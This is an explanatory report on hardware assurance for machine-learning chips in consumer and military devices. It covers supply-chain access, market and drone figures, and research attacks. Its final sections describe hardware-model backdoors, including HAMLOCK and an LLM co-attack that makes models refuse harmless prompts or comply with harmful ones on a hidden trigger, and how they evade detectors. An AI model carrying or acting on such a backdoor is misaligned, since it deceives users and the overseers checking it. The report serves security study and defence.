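# Hardware assurance for machine-learning devices in consumer and military use

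## How a trained model gets into a device, and who handles the chip on the way

Hardware assurance is the level of confidence that an electronic device has no unexpected features or behaviour put there by an adversary. The idea comes from defence purchasing. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which helps write the Pentagon's guidance on chips, formally defined the term in *DoD Microelectronics* (2022). The definition requires evidence for the confidence, and also covers known vulnerabilities that would let an adversary influence the system. The effects it covers range from poor reliability and outright failure to complex changes in what the device does.

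The same concern now applies to phones, cameras, robots, drones and weapons that run machine-learning models. Their chips pass through many companies, often in several countries, and some of those companies could alter a chip or copy what is on it.

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change made to a chip's circuits during design or manufacture. Engineers describe a Trojan by its trigger, the rare condition that activates it, and its payload, the effect it then has, such as a wrong answer or a leaked secret. Because the trigger is rare, an infected chip can pass ordinary tests.

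Chips can also leak information without being tampered with, through side channels, which are physical traces of computation such as power use or radio emission. The threat catalogue of ORSHIN, a hardware-security research project, lists several ways to extract a cryptographic key by measuring power consumption.

### What running a model involves

A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers learned from data. These numbers are its weights, and they usually stay fixed once the device ships. In a neural network, the weights belong to layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the products and usually passes the sum through a simple function. Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, write this for a whole layer as

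H_l = f_l(W_l · H_{l−1})

Here H_{l−1} is the list of numbers from the previous layer, W_l is the table of weights for layer l, f_l is the simple function, and H_l is the list passed to the next layer. The first list is the input, such as the pixel values of a picture, and the last is the answer, perhaps one score for "person" and another for "no person".

In a smart camera, the firmware (the software built into the device) copies the model's weights from permanent storage into working memory, and the image sensor delivers a frame. An accelerator, a circuit designed to do the model's arithmetic quickly and with little power, then runs the frame through the model's layers to produce scores. Other software acts on the scores by sending an alert or unlocking a door. No person checks the arithmetic before the device acts, so an error can directly affect what it does.

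The *2026 Annual Report* (2026) of Ambarella, a Californian company that designs camera chips, gives a range of model sizes from tens of thousands of weights to 34 billion. At one byte per weight, the largest would fill 34 gigabytes, far more than a processor holds on its own chip. Large models therefore sit in separate memory chips, and their weights travel across the circuit board to the processor.

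Device makers have several kinds of hardware to choose from:

| Hardware | What it is | How the model gets in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phone processor | A mass-produced chip combining general-purpose cores, graphics and an accelerator | The phone maker or an app loads it as software |
| Embedded GPU module | A small ready-made board with a graphics processor and memory, such as Nvidia's Jetson, for robots and drones | The device maker loads it as software |
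| FPGA | A chip whose circuits take shape after manufacture, when someone loads a configuration file | The file sets up circuits to run the model; the weights come in the file or from memory |
| ASIC | A chip designed for one purpose, whose circuits nobody can change after manufacture | The weights load from memory, or the designer wires them into the circuits |

A company that buys phone processors or GPU modules controls the software but has to trust the circuits. With an FPGA, the factory makes a general-purpose chip and does not need to see the buyer's design, but anyone who can replace the configuration file can replace the circuits. An ASIC with wired-in weights is faster and uses less power, but Clements and Lao point out that the chip's manufacturer can read the model's structure and every weight from the design files.

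The vast majority of chips in US defence systems are commercial off-the-shelf components, according to the U.S. Air Force's *MQA Report*, and the Pentagon develops custom chips only as a last resort.

### Why most chip companies own no factory

Most chip companies are fabless, meaning that they design chips and pay outside factories, called foundries, to make them. The main reason is cost. The cost of a new leading-edge factory is usually put at $20 billion, though Lapedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, suggests $55 billion or more. ICLE, a law-and-economics research centre, notes that a factory's owner also has to guess how much capacity to build, and for which generation of chips, when the market may not exist yet. A bad guess leaves the plant idle. A foundry can spread that risk over many customers, and standard design tools have made it cheaper for designers and factories to work together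 at a distance.

The arrangement makes a company more dependent on others than it would be with its own factory. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) lists what has to go right: the design files must reach the foundry securely, nobody must tamper with the masks and wafers in transit, and the foundry must follow the layout exactly.

### One camera chip, step by step

Ambarella is a convenient example because it names its suppliers in its filings, where it discusses business risk and alleges no tampering. The filings show who has access to its chips, but they do not show that anyone has misused that access.

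A chip begins as a list of requirements. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US standards institute NIST, divides a chip's life into eight stages and places customers, designers, planners and finance staff at the requirements stage. An insider there could copy the product plans, or weaken the chip by leaving a protection such as encrypted memory out of the requirements. The ASIC threat catalogue that NSA released in August 2026 includes design requirements among its 18 categories of compromise, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*.

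Some of the circuit blocks come ready-made from other companies, as third-party IP. Ambarella licenses such technology, and one of its automotive chips contains processor cores from the British firm Arm. A vendor could hide an extra function in a block, and the buyer would struggle to find it by testing, because a block with 128 input wires has about 3 × 10^38 possible input combinations. In *Supply Chain Threats Against Integrated Circuits*, a white paper for Intel, Areno (2020) concludes that exhaustive testing is statistically impossible in most cases. Suppliers also receive confidential details of the customer's design, and Areno warns that a company that breaks its non-disclosure agreement may never report the breach.

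Ambarella's engineers produce the rest of the design with software bought from outside vendors. The software turns a description of what the chip should do into a layout of transistors and wires. Engineers with access to the design network can copy or change the files, and a tampered tool could do the same. Areno describes tools that send design files to an outside server, and tools that add Trojan circuitry that stays inactive until it receives a particular input. Many plug-ins for these tools have no digital signature, so an attacker on the network could replace one during download.

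Rekhi and colleagues rate the designer as the most dangerous party for inserting Trojans. They score a conspiracy of all relevant parties at 10, one without the manufacturer at 8, and one without the designer at 6. A designer knows the circuit well enough to pick a trigger that almost never occurs, whereas a factory has to fit extra parts into a finished layout, where they are easier to detect. The scores are useful because people often treat the foreign factory as the whole problem, but they are a ranking by judgement and do not measure how much worse one case is than another.

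The finished layout goes to a foundry. Samsung makes most of Ambarella's chips, in Austin, Texas, and in South Korea. The foundry uses masks, a kind of stencil, to print the layout on silicon wafers layer by layer. Because the foundry needs the complete layout, it can copy the design. It could also make more chips than it reports and sell the surplus. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* adds that a compromised foundry, a single rogue engineer or someone who intercepts the layout file could insert, replace or alter parts of the circuit.

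Foundries also contribute to a chip's design by supplying libraries of standard cells, the small pre-drawn circuits that make up a layout. *LIB-TRAP* (2026) proposes an attack that hides a Trojan's payload inside one of these cells. Designers have tried to protect themselves with logic locking, which adds gates to a circuit so that it works properly only after someone loads a secret key. But *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (2026), an analysis of attacks through chip-design software, cites an attack that broke every scheme tested in one family of locks by exploiting the way design tools optimise locked circuits.

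Packaging and testing involve more companies. According to Ambarella, Samsung uses Signetics and STATS ChipPAC for assembly and the first test. When Ambarella buys bare chips, ASE packages them. Sigurd or King Yuan then runs the final test. Staff at these firms could swap one chip for another, or falsify a result so that an altered chip passes. They could not add circuits to the silicon, which Rekhi and colleagues consider possible only before packaging. Ambarella writes the test software and its engineers supervise the final test, so a tester would have to falsify a result without those engineers noticing.

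After manufacture, somebody has to load the chip's secrets, such as cryptographic keys, and set the electronic fuses that disable functions meant only for the factory. A dishonest technician could keep a copy of the keys, load weak ones or leave a fuse in the wrong state. Ambarella's finished chips move through its main warehouse, in Hong Kong, and through distributors, and anyone who handles them on the way could mix in counterfeits. One distributor, WT Microelectronics, accounted for about 53% of Ambarella's revenue in the year to January 2024.

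Workers at a contract manufacturer such as Chicony Electronics, which builds devices for several brands, mount the chip on a circuit board beside memory, an image sensor and parts from other suppliers. An attacker at this step no longer needs a chip factory. Areno describes a look-alike component with an added function. It is easy to slip in where the assembler checks parts only by eye, although unusual power draw might reveal it once someone switches it on.

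The model is loaded onto the chip only at this stage. The camera maker can build its network in a common tool such as PyTorch or TensorFlow and convert it with Ambarella's software, and the factory can load the result along with the firmware. Unless the maker has encrypted the file, whoever holds it can copy the whole model without touching the silicon, or replace it with a different one. Areno observes that much firmware sits in memory with no check on its integrity before it runs, so someone who handles the device after it leaves the factory could replace the firmware too. NSA's 2026 guidance for ASICs does not cover this step. Rambus, a company that sells chip IP, explains in its account of the documents that firmware and software are outside their scope.

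After its last test, the finished camera travels to a shop or a buyer, and someone could open it on the way. Discarded chips often come back in new hardware, so disposal matters too. SEMI, the chip industry's trade body, says no single company can see the whole chain.

### Integrity, secrecy and supply

A buyer wants integrity, meaning that the camera does what its designers intended and nothing else. The buyer also wants secrecy, meaning that the model and the pictures that pass through it stay private, and a continued supply of cameras, parts and repairs.

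These properties can fail separately. A chip that matches its design exactly may still leak its weights through a side channel, and one with perfect integrity and no leaks may become impossible to buy, even without an adversary. Ambarella, for example, has each of its chips made at one site, expects that moving production could take two quarters or more, and warns that its suppliers may favour companies that make chips for AI data centres.

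Improving one property sometimes weakens another. A second foundry would make Ambarella's supply safer, but it would also give another company a complete copy of the layout. Moving a foundry to friendly territory may help with both supply and tampering at the factory, but it does nothing about a Trojan introduced earlier through third-party IP.

Hardware assurance, as the NSA uses the term, is mainly about integrity. Rambus reports that the 2026 guidance generally treats confidentiality as a separate security concern, except where the two overlap. A chip could therefore satisfy an assurance rule without keeping its model secret.

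### A prediction from 2018

Clements and Lao studied Trojans in a neural network's circuits because they thought it "highly plausible" that trained models would soon be pervasive in consumer electronics and military equipment. As far as they knew when they published their paper in June 2018, nobody working on attacks against machine learning had analysed the chip supply chain, and their experiment was the first of its kind.

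Ambarella's shipments support the commercial half of the prediction. By May 2026 the company alone had shipped about 45 million chips that run trained models, for security cameras, cars, drones and other products, and the average price across all its processors was about $15. Its customers load their own networks as software, in more than 200 architectures, so the foundry, Samsung, gets the circuits but not the model. The company that loads the firmware does get the model. Clements and Lao supposed that designers might instead wire the weights into the silicon, which would give the foundry the model.

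## Why putting models into consumer and military devices raises the stakes

Ambarella is one of many suppliers, but market-wide figures for 2025 and 2026 also support Clements and Lao's prediction for consumer electronics. Military use has grown quickly too, most visibly in Ukraine, although people still choose most targets.

### How far models have spread

Market researchers count these devices separately for each type of product. The most recent figures for phones are in Counterpoint Research's *GenAI Smartphone Share to Rise to 45% of Global Shipments in 2026* (2026), which covers phones powerful enough for generative AI, models that write text or edit pictures. Gartner (2025) made forecasts for "AI PCs", computers sold to run models locally. Robot counts appear in *Global Home Cleaning Robot Market 2025* (2026), from the market-research firm IDC, and *Executive Summary World Robotics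 2025* (2025), from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR).

| Device | Number | Who counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phones able to run generative AI | 36% of shipments in 2025; forecast for 2026, 45% of 1.08 billion | Counterpoint Research |
| AI PCs | 38 million in 2024; forecasts of 78 million for 2025 and 143 million for 2026 | Gartner |
| Household cleaning robots | 32.7 million in 2025 | IDC |
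| Consumer robots of all kinds | 20.1 million in 2024 | IFR |

The phone forecast is about 486 million units in 2026. The first generative-AI phones went on sale in late 2023, and total shipments passed 500 million less than two years later, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global GenAI Smartphone Cumulative Shipments Surpass 500 Million* (2025). The count leaves out older phones that run smaller models, such as those that recognise the owner's face. It includes many phones whose owners seldom use the new features, as Counterpoint's research director points out.

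Gartner's PC forecast for 2026, made in August 2025, now looks too high. Total PC shipments fell by 20.1% in the third quarter of 2026, according to IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026). AI PCs could still reach the 55% share that Gartner expected, but the total market would be smaller.

The robot counts are inconsistent. IDC's growth rate implies about 27 million cleaning robots in 2024, a third more than IFR's figure for all consumer robots that year. IDC also counts cleaning robots whether or not they run a trained model, though it describes manufacturers using AI to recognise obstacles, plan routes and detect stains. For cameras and cars, Ambarella's 45 million chips are a minimum, since the figure excludes competitors' chips.

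Military numbers are less certain, because they often come from unnamed officials or from one side in a war. Most of them concern Ukraine, where the typical weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot flies by watching video from its camera. Ukraine's forces expected to receive about 3 million of them in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* (2025). Radio jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone, so developers added terminal guidance, in which a model on board steers the drone over the last stretch to its target. Trench Art, a site that covers military affairs, dates the large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 on short-range FPV drones and to 2026 on longer-range winged drones.

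One of the longer-range weapons is the Hornet, a loitering munition (a drone that can circle before it dives onto a target) with a range of more than 200 km. In September 2026 a defence source told the military publisher Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). The Pentagon is also paying the drone company Auterion for 33,000 AI strike kits for Ukraine, according to a Financial Times story summarised by Euromaidan Press. That is a large order for a weapon containing a trained model, but it equals only about 1% of the FPV drones that Ukraine expected in 2025.

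Guidance is also a narrower task than deciding whom to attack. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that such systems typically do not find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves. In March 2026, KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* still described military AI as mainly "human-in-the-loop", meaning that a person takes part in the decision.

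### What a model adds to the cost of a bad chip

People usually notice when an ordinary circuit, such as a calculator's, fails, because they know what it should have done. Users expect a trained model to be wrong some of the time, so when a bad chip produces a wrong output, it looks like another model error. A Ukrainian soldier whose unit tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "raw, unfinished tech" and had trouble with vehicles on uneven ground. If a sabotaged drone missed such a vehicle, the unit would have little reason to suspect the chip. Clements and Lao give a medical example, in which someone who profits from a drug alters a diagnostic device to misdiagnose selected patients.

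Suppose a drone's model misses one target in ten. Over 1,000 attacks, its users would expect about 100 misses, but chance alone would often shift the total by ten either way. They could not distinguish ten extra misses caused by a Trojan from that variation. The Trojan would be easier to detect if all ten misses involved the same type of vehicle and users recorded misses by vehicle type.

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025), a paper on attacks that combine an altered model with an altered chip, argues that such sabotage would pass for a random hardware glitch. An investigator would then have to rule out a plausible accident, which is harder than finding an obvious break-in. One good test is to run the original camera frame through a copy of the model on a different processor. If the answer differs from the device's, that would point to the hardware. But the frame is lost if a drone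 explodes on impact before transmitting it, and a household robot may never have saved it.

These devices also act on a model's output, often before anyone can check it. On 6 July 2026 a small winged Russian drone hit a wall in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and the wreckage killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators believe that Russian forces had programmed the drone to fly to a petrol station, where a model on board would take over, recognise objects such as propane tanks and steer towards them. The New York Times reported their account, followed by Digi.no's Norwegian news report *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina*. Some headlines called the drone fully autonomous, which is an overstatement if people had already chosen the petrol station. The attack can be explained without a tampered chip, but a drone of this kind has no pilot in its last seconds,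 so nobody could correct a wrong output from its processor.

According to IDC, 1.32 million of the robotic lawn mowers sold in 2025 need no boundary wire. They navigate with satellite positioning, cameras and laser sensors. If a chip fault stops such a mower from recognising a foot, the blades keep turning.

Mass production multiplies the damage from tampering, because altering a chip's design or its masks changes every copy the factory then makes, rather than the single device in an intercepted parcel. The Chinese company Roborock (2026) says it shipped 5.8 million cleaning robots in 2025. If a tenth of them used the same altered processor, it would be in 580,000 machines, many of them with cameras inside people's homes. The 33,000 strike kits are a smaller group, but a fault they shared could appear across the front at once. Each extra copy also gives somebody another chance to open one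 and find the change, but finding it would not repair the devices already sold. The maker could sometimes send an update that avoids the bad circuit, and would otherwise have to replace the hardware.

Many of these devices run for years, and their owners never look at the processor. Counterpoint expects people to keep phones longer and buy more refurbished ones because memory has become expensive, so a chip made in 2026 may pass through two or three owners. Amgain and colleagues point out that an attacker could design a Trojan to stay dormant until a military system had been in service for months, well after its acceptance tests. This concern applies to a security camera or a computer inside an armoured vehicle, but hardly to an attack drone, which flies once.

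Finally, an adversary can get hold of the device. Anyone can buy a consumer product and take it apart, and armies lose equipment on the battlefield. Katola (2026) reported in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that Ukrainian investigators found the computer from the Zaporizhzhia drone in the wreckage, with its software unencrypted and its object-recognition code still readable. Someone who knows what a drone looks for can hide or cover those objects, or build decoys. If the chip does not protect the model's weights, a captured device may expose them as well, which compromises the model's secrecy but not its integrity.

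### The same parts in consumer and military equipment

The readable computer in Zaporizhzhia was an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a commercial GPU module. Ukrainian military intelligence has found boards from the same family in several other Russian weapons. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* describes one in the V2U attack drone, inside a computer made by the Chinese company Leetop. In June 2025 Ukrainian forces shot down a new version of the Shahed, a long-range attack drone, and specialists found a Jetson Orin and an infrared camera in it, according to *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025).

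The most specific identification is of a chip from a destroyed S-71M cruise missile. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* matches the chip's marking, TE980M-A1, to the 16-gigabyte Jetson Orin NX, a board intended mainly for commercial robots, autonomous machines and computer vision.

All these finds come from Ukrainian authorities, who have an interest in embarrassing Russia's suppliers. But outsiders can check the photographs and markings, and Nvidia's reply addressed how such boards are distributed. "Pre-owned Jetsons are available through many reseller channels," the company said, according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile*. Nvidia had closed its Russian offices in 2022, the year before this version went on sale, so Russia must have obtained it indirectly. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian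 drone kills three Ukrainians*, likewise traces the Zaporizhzhia computer to a product that Nvidia does not sell in Russia but resellers offer.

These reports give no sign that anyone had tampered with the boards, but they show that Russia accepted parts with an unknown history for military use, evidently deciding that the risk was worth taking. A second-hand board may have passed through several owners, any of whom could have changed its firmware, and the buyer cannot ask the manufacturer to vouch for it.

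Western forces adapt commercial technology more openly. The US Army's IVAS goggles, which overlay maps and other information on a soldier's view, began as Microsoft's HoloLens headset. In May 2025, Meta and the weapons company Anduril announced that they would jointly build headsets for soldiers using technology Meta had developed for consumer products. Such headsets need cameras, displays and low-power processors, which the consumer company has already paid to develop.

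Using the same chips in consumer and military devices gives a hostile government a reason to tamper with ordinary chips. Clements and Lao suggest that a government could press a foundry or a designer to alter products bound for other countries. If the same processor goes into toys, factory robots and weapons, the attacker does not need to know in advance which copies an army will buy, because the attacker can design the alteration to activate on an input that only a military user is likely to produce.

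### Why defence buyers depend on commercial chipmakers

An army that distrusts commercial chips can seldom order its own version of the most advanced processors, because it buys too few to spread the development cost. Developing one consumer chip can cost up to a billion dollars, according to the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024). Spread over 100,000 chips, that is $10,000 each before manufacturing costs. Apple alone shipped 55.8 million phones in the second quarter of 2026, according to IDC analysts Popal, Kaur and colleagues (2026). Spread over that many phones, a billion dollars is about $18 each.

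The National Academies say that raising an order from 10,000 to 100,000 units would still fall short of the volume modern chip development needs, and that attempts to pool military demand have largely failed. They attribute this to the Pentagon buying many different parts in small quantities, not to bad management, and companies in other small markets have the same problem. Even Ukraine's 3 million FPV drones, an enormous number for a weapon, equal only about 5% of Apple's phones for a single quarter.

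The US military was a major customer of the early chip industry and influenced how quickly the industry developed. Leading chip companies now do not seek military business and sometimes avoid it, because the orders are small, purchasing is slow, and the security and export rules are strict. Most of the advanced chips that military AI needs are made outside the United States, largely in foreign-owned factories.

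The Pentagon's security rules widened its gap with private companies. The National Academies estimate that it would have had to start around 2018 to have its own AI supercomputer when those companies did. Any chips it made for itself would then have had to use a 90-nanometre process, the most advanced available through its Trusted Foundry programme. Phones released that year already had 7-nanometre processors, which fit far more transistors into the same area. The National Academies also doubt that the Pentagon could produce competitive designs for the newest processes, even with free use of a modern plant.

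Radar and electronic warfare are exceptions because they need unusual frequencies and power levels, and the Pentagon has kept a group of specialised manufacturers in business to supply them. The dependence is greatest in digital processors, which are also the chips that run trained models. The National Academies therefore want the Pentagon to become a "fast follower", the first military in the world to use each new commercial technology. They accept that it will have to tolerate more risk than in the past.

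### Who is harmed, who can inspect and who can refuse

In both consumer and military devices, the person who chooses the chip usually doesn't suffer when it fails. A camera company picks a processor, but a failure affects the family using the camera. A procurement office or contractor picks one for a drone, but a failure harms the soldiers who rely on the drone and anyone near where it lands. The severity of the harm also differs. A bad chip in a vacuum cleaner might cause it to film a bedroom or knock over a lamp, while one in a weapon can kill people who had no part in buying it. Cars fall between the two because they are consumer products that can kill.

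Consumer and military devices are open to different kinds of inspection. A household cannot examine a processor, but independent researchers can buy the same product and publish what they find. Few outsiders can examine a weapon, apart from an enemy who recovers its remains. Defence ministries have laboratories and can demand records from their contractors. But when the part is commercial, the chipmaker decides how much of the design to show, and a customer for 10,000 units has little leverage to insist on more. A phone company ordering 50 million can ask for much more, though it may choose not to.

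Consumers and governments both find it hard to avoid buying a particular chip. A family can choose another brand of camera, but both brands may contain the same chip, and the chip is unlikely to be listed on the box. A government can ban a supplier and enforce the ban on its own contractors, but it then needs another company to make the part, and for the most advanced chips there may be only one or two candidates. Sellers also have limited control over who uses their chips. A chip company can turn down the Pentagon's business, but Nvidia's refusal to sell in Russia did not keep its boards out of Russian missiles.

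### Whether software is the bigger danger

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that chips are the wrong place to look for attacks. Someone who takes over a manufacturer's update server can replace the model on every connected device in a day, then restore the old one and leave little trace. A hardware Trojan requires access to a design team or a factory long before the product is on sale, and its maker cannot easily correct a mistake. Counterpoint reports that software updates gave more than 250 million existing phone users some generative AI features without any change to the hardware. It also reports that Google's Gemini models now support Apple's Siri, Samsung's Galaxy AI and the phones that big Chinese brands sell abroad. One compromised model supplier could therefore affect phones with different chips.

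Sceptics have the better case on how likely hardware attacks are. Amgain and colleagues, who have good reason to stress the danger, acknowledge that nobody has observed widespread incidents involving the accelerators that run neural networks. For most households, a weak password, a device that no longer gets updates or a careless cloud provider is more likely to cause trouble than an altered circuit.

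Software updates cannot repair an altered chip. The owner of a hacked camera can erase it and install clean software, but the new software runs on the same circuits, as does any security check the camera performs on itself. A maker who had verified every line of code would still not know what the device would do, because the chip could have been altered.

Gartner lists less reliance on cloud services and better protection for users' data among the advantages of running models on local devices instead of in data centres. Running models locally removes some opportunities for an attacker, but it leaves more of the work to a processor that the buyer cannot inspect. In the extreme case, a drone flying through jamming cannot reach a cloud service or receive an update, so its behaviour depends entirely on its circuits and whatever was loaded before launch.

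## How an altered chip can change what a model does

Clements and Lao started with the case that gives an attacker the most information. Their attacker could read the whole model from the design files of an ASIC with wired-in weights, but did not have the training data or the test pictures that the designer would use to check the finished chip. The attacker aimed to change the model's answer for one chosen picture without changing its answers for any of the test pictures.

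Someone who knows the weights can calculate the numbers that a picture produces in every layer, and how far the final scores would move if any one neuron's output changed. For a given picture, a few neurons matter much more than the rest, and the altered circuit changes only those:

H̃_l = H_l + p

Here H_l is layer l's normal output for the chosen picture, p is the change the Trojan makes, and H̃_l is the list sent to the next layer. Nearly all the entries in p are zero. The Trojan adds p only when the numbers arriving at the layer match those of the chosen picture, so it doesn't affect other pictures.

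Clements and Lao tried this on two seven-layer image classifiers. One read handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection with more than 99% accuracy, and the other sorted the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten categories with more than 80% accuracy. The altered networks gave the same predictions as the originals on every test picture.

According to the paper's abstract, forcing the digit classifier to give an answer of the attacker's choice takes a change to 0.03% of the neurons in its fifth layer, or about two of 5,880. In the paper's results, however, that figure is for forcing any wrong answer. Forcing a chosen answer took 0.39% of the layer, or about 23 neurons, and worked in 99% of attempts. Which figure matters depends on the attacker's aim. Making a drone miss a vehicle requires only a wrong answer, but making a door camera recognise the attacker as the owner requires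 a particular one.

The number of neurons that an attacker must alter also depends on the network. When the trigger was a random image, forcing a chosen answer took changes to about five neurons in the same layer if the neurons' outputs had no upper limit, and about 89 if a function kept every output between −1 and 1.

All of these experiments were software simulations. Clements and Lao sketched possible circuits but built no chip, so they could not measure a Trojan's size or power use. Counting neurons also leaves out the circuitry needed to recognise the chosen picture. A Trojan tied to one picture has limited use in a camera, which rarely records exactly the same frame twice.

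### Swapping weights inside a commercial accelerator

Attackers who work only in software had already found ways to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a pattern that can appear in many different inputs. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on tampered models, gives the example of a yellow sticker on a stop sign. The model identifies ordinary stop signs correctly but misidentifies any with the sticker, so its user will not learn of the problem until such a sign appears.

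In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) moved this kind of backdoor into the chip. They also dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the model in advance. When a company designs an accelerator, the model it will run often does not exist yet.

One attack uses a hardware Trojan that does nothing until someone programs it. An attacker first hides the circuit in the accelerator during design or manufacture. Once the product is in use, the attacker obtains its model, works out a small set of weights to change and loads the replacements into the Trojan. From then on, the Trojan swaps in the replacements as the original weights enter the accelerator. The model file in the device's storage stays the same, so it would pass a cryptographic check.

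Warnecke and colleagues put the Trojan into a commercial Xilinx accelerator design running on an FPGA board and tested it on a model that recognises traffic signs. The trigger was a square patch covering 6.25% of the picture. When the Trojan replaced 30 of the model's weights, the patch made the model classify a stop sign as a right-of-way sign 78.15% of the time. Replacing 40 or more raised the rate to about 83%. Accuracy on ordinary signs stayed at about 94%, the same as for the unaltered model once converted to the accelerator's 8-bit format. The Trojan made the accelerator's circuit 0.24% larger and no slower.

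The attacker needs access twice, first to the chip's design or production and later to the product in the field. Warnecke and colleagues suggest that the second access could come through a car workshop, a break-in, a remote connection or the company that supplies the model. They admit that this is a lot to assume, but think a government or a multinational company could manage it. Their demonstration did not fully test the second step, because they loaded the replacement weights by reconfiguring the FPGA. An ASIC cannot be reconfigured this way and would need a hidden loading channel, which they did not build.

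### Splitting the backdoor between the model and the chip

Amgain and colleagues removed the need to store replacement weights on the chip. Their HAMLOCK attack leaves the work of recognising the trigger to the model. The attacker adjusts the weights slightly, so that between one and three neurons produce unusually high values when a small pattern appears in a picture. On an ordinary chip this makes no difference to the answer. The altered chip contains one small circuit that detects the high values and another that then raises the score of the attacker's chosen category. If x′ is a picture with the pattern in it, y is the correct answer and t is the attacker's, then

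model(x′) = y on an unaltered chip
model(x′) = t on the altered chip

For pictures without the pattern, both chips should give the same answer.

This attacker must control both the weights and the circuits. Amgain and colleagues imagine a company that hands its model to a hardware supplier, which builds an FPGA or ASIC accelerator to run it. The supplier also needs sample images, about 100 in the version of the attack that uses three neurons.

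Researchers tested the attack on four image collections, the largest of which, ImageNet, has 1,000 categories. The trigger pattern was a three-by-three-pixel square, which existing defences can easily detect in an ordinary backdoor. The pattern produced the attacker's answer at most 0.6% of the time without the altered hardware, but with it the single-neuron version of the attack succeeded every time and the three-neuron version succeeded in 93% to 100% of cases. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by up to 2.8 percentage points, but a buyer would need the original model to notice the drop.

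For comparison, Amgain and colleagues also planted a conventional backdoor, contained entirely in the weights. Two detectors that inspect a model's internals as it runs flagged between 81% and 100% of the pictures that carried its trigger. The same detectors did no better than guessing on the HAMLOCK model when it ran on unaltered hardware, because it was giving the right answers. Retraining did not remove the attack either, and the single-neuron version still worked every time on the altered chip.

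The added circuits are tiny. Chip-design software estimated their area at 71 to 100 square micrometres in a 45-nanometre process, or at most 0.1% of the accelerator's area. They used less than 0.1% of the power in two of the three accelerators and up to 3.4% in the third, a very compact design. The Trojan was the same size in each, so the percentages depend heavily on the accelerator around it. The researchers ran no hardware tests to look for the Trojan, but argued that such tests would be impractical for so small a change.

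### Extending the attack to language models

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so raising a single score will not make it produce a coherent answer of the attacker's choosing. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that instead puts the unwanted behaviour into the weights, but makes it depend on internal values that ordinary text is very unlikely to produce. When the altered chip detects the trigger, it supplies those values once, and the model writes the rest of the reply without further help from the Trojan. As with HAMLOCK, the attacker is a supplier with access to both the weights and the accelerator design.

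Most of the experiments used small open models, including Qwen2.5-3B (about 3 billion weights) and Llama-2-7B (about 7 billion). The table shows how often the model gave the reply the attacker intended when the prompt contained the trigger.

| Attacker's aim | Model | Unaltered chip | Altered chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse a harmless request | Qwen2.5-3B | 3.3% | 99.9% |
| | Llama-2-7B | 9.4% | 99.7% |
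| Comply with a harmful request | Qwen2.5-3B | 3.1% | 82.4% |
| | Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 82.0% |
| Make a negative remark about a topic | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5% | 96.7% |
| | Llama-2-7B | 1.2% | 90.1% |

On two larger models, one with 70 billion weights, the rates ranged from 69% to 96%. Scores on a standard knowledge test changed by less than one percentage point.

In another version, the trigger was a word the model wrote itself. The user's prompt did not contain it, so a filter on incoming text would not have caught it. This version made the two small models refuse in 99.7% and 99.9% of cases.

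Amgain and colleagues measured how much circuitry the Trojan adds by inserting it into a much smaller system, an open-source FPGA design for a toy language model with about 260,000 weights. The Trojan added four lookup tables (small logic elements) to the design's roughly 233,000, and six flip-flops (small memory elements) to its roughly 142,000. In simulation, the circuit changed the intended values, but the team did not test whether the toy model then gave the attacker's reply. The success rates come from models thousands of times larger than the toy model, the only one for which the researchers designed the circuit. They did no physical tests, such as measuring the chip's power use.

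### A change that enters through the design tools

The supplier in those two attacks has to know the model. In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) assumed an attacker who has neither the model nor its training data, but can change the software that turns models into circuits. They used FINN, an open-source tool that generates an FPGA accelerator from a trained network. A dishonest developer could make the change, as could anyone else who controlled part of the software that FINN runs on. The change leaves the customer's model and weights as they were and adds the Trojan to the circuit description that FINN writes.

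The trigger in this case is the number of pictures that the accelerator has processed. The Trojan counts them and, when it reaches a set number, interferes with the final scores. It can act on every fifth picture, for example, or on every picture from the fifth onwards.

Ahmed and colleagues ran the altered accelerators on an inexpensive FPGA board, using networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs). The most damaging version forced every later picture into one category. Accuracy fell from 92.96% to 10.12% on the digits and from 84.19% to 10.00% on the photographs, which is no better than guessing among ten categories. When the Trojan acted only on every fifth digit, accuracy fell to 76.20%. This is close to the expected figure, because four digits in five are processed normally and the fifth is right only if it belongs to the forced category. The mildest version lowered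 accuracy by 0.9 percentage points.

This Trojan used more hardware than the others. It increased the number of lookup tables by up to 6.7% and flip-flops by up to 7.5% in the small digit network, and by up to 2.5% and 4.0% in the larger one. Speed and power use hardly changed.

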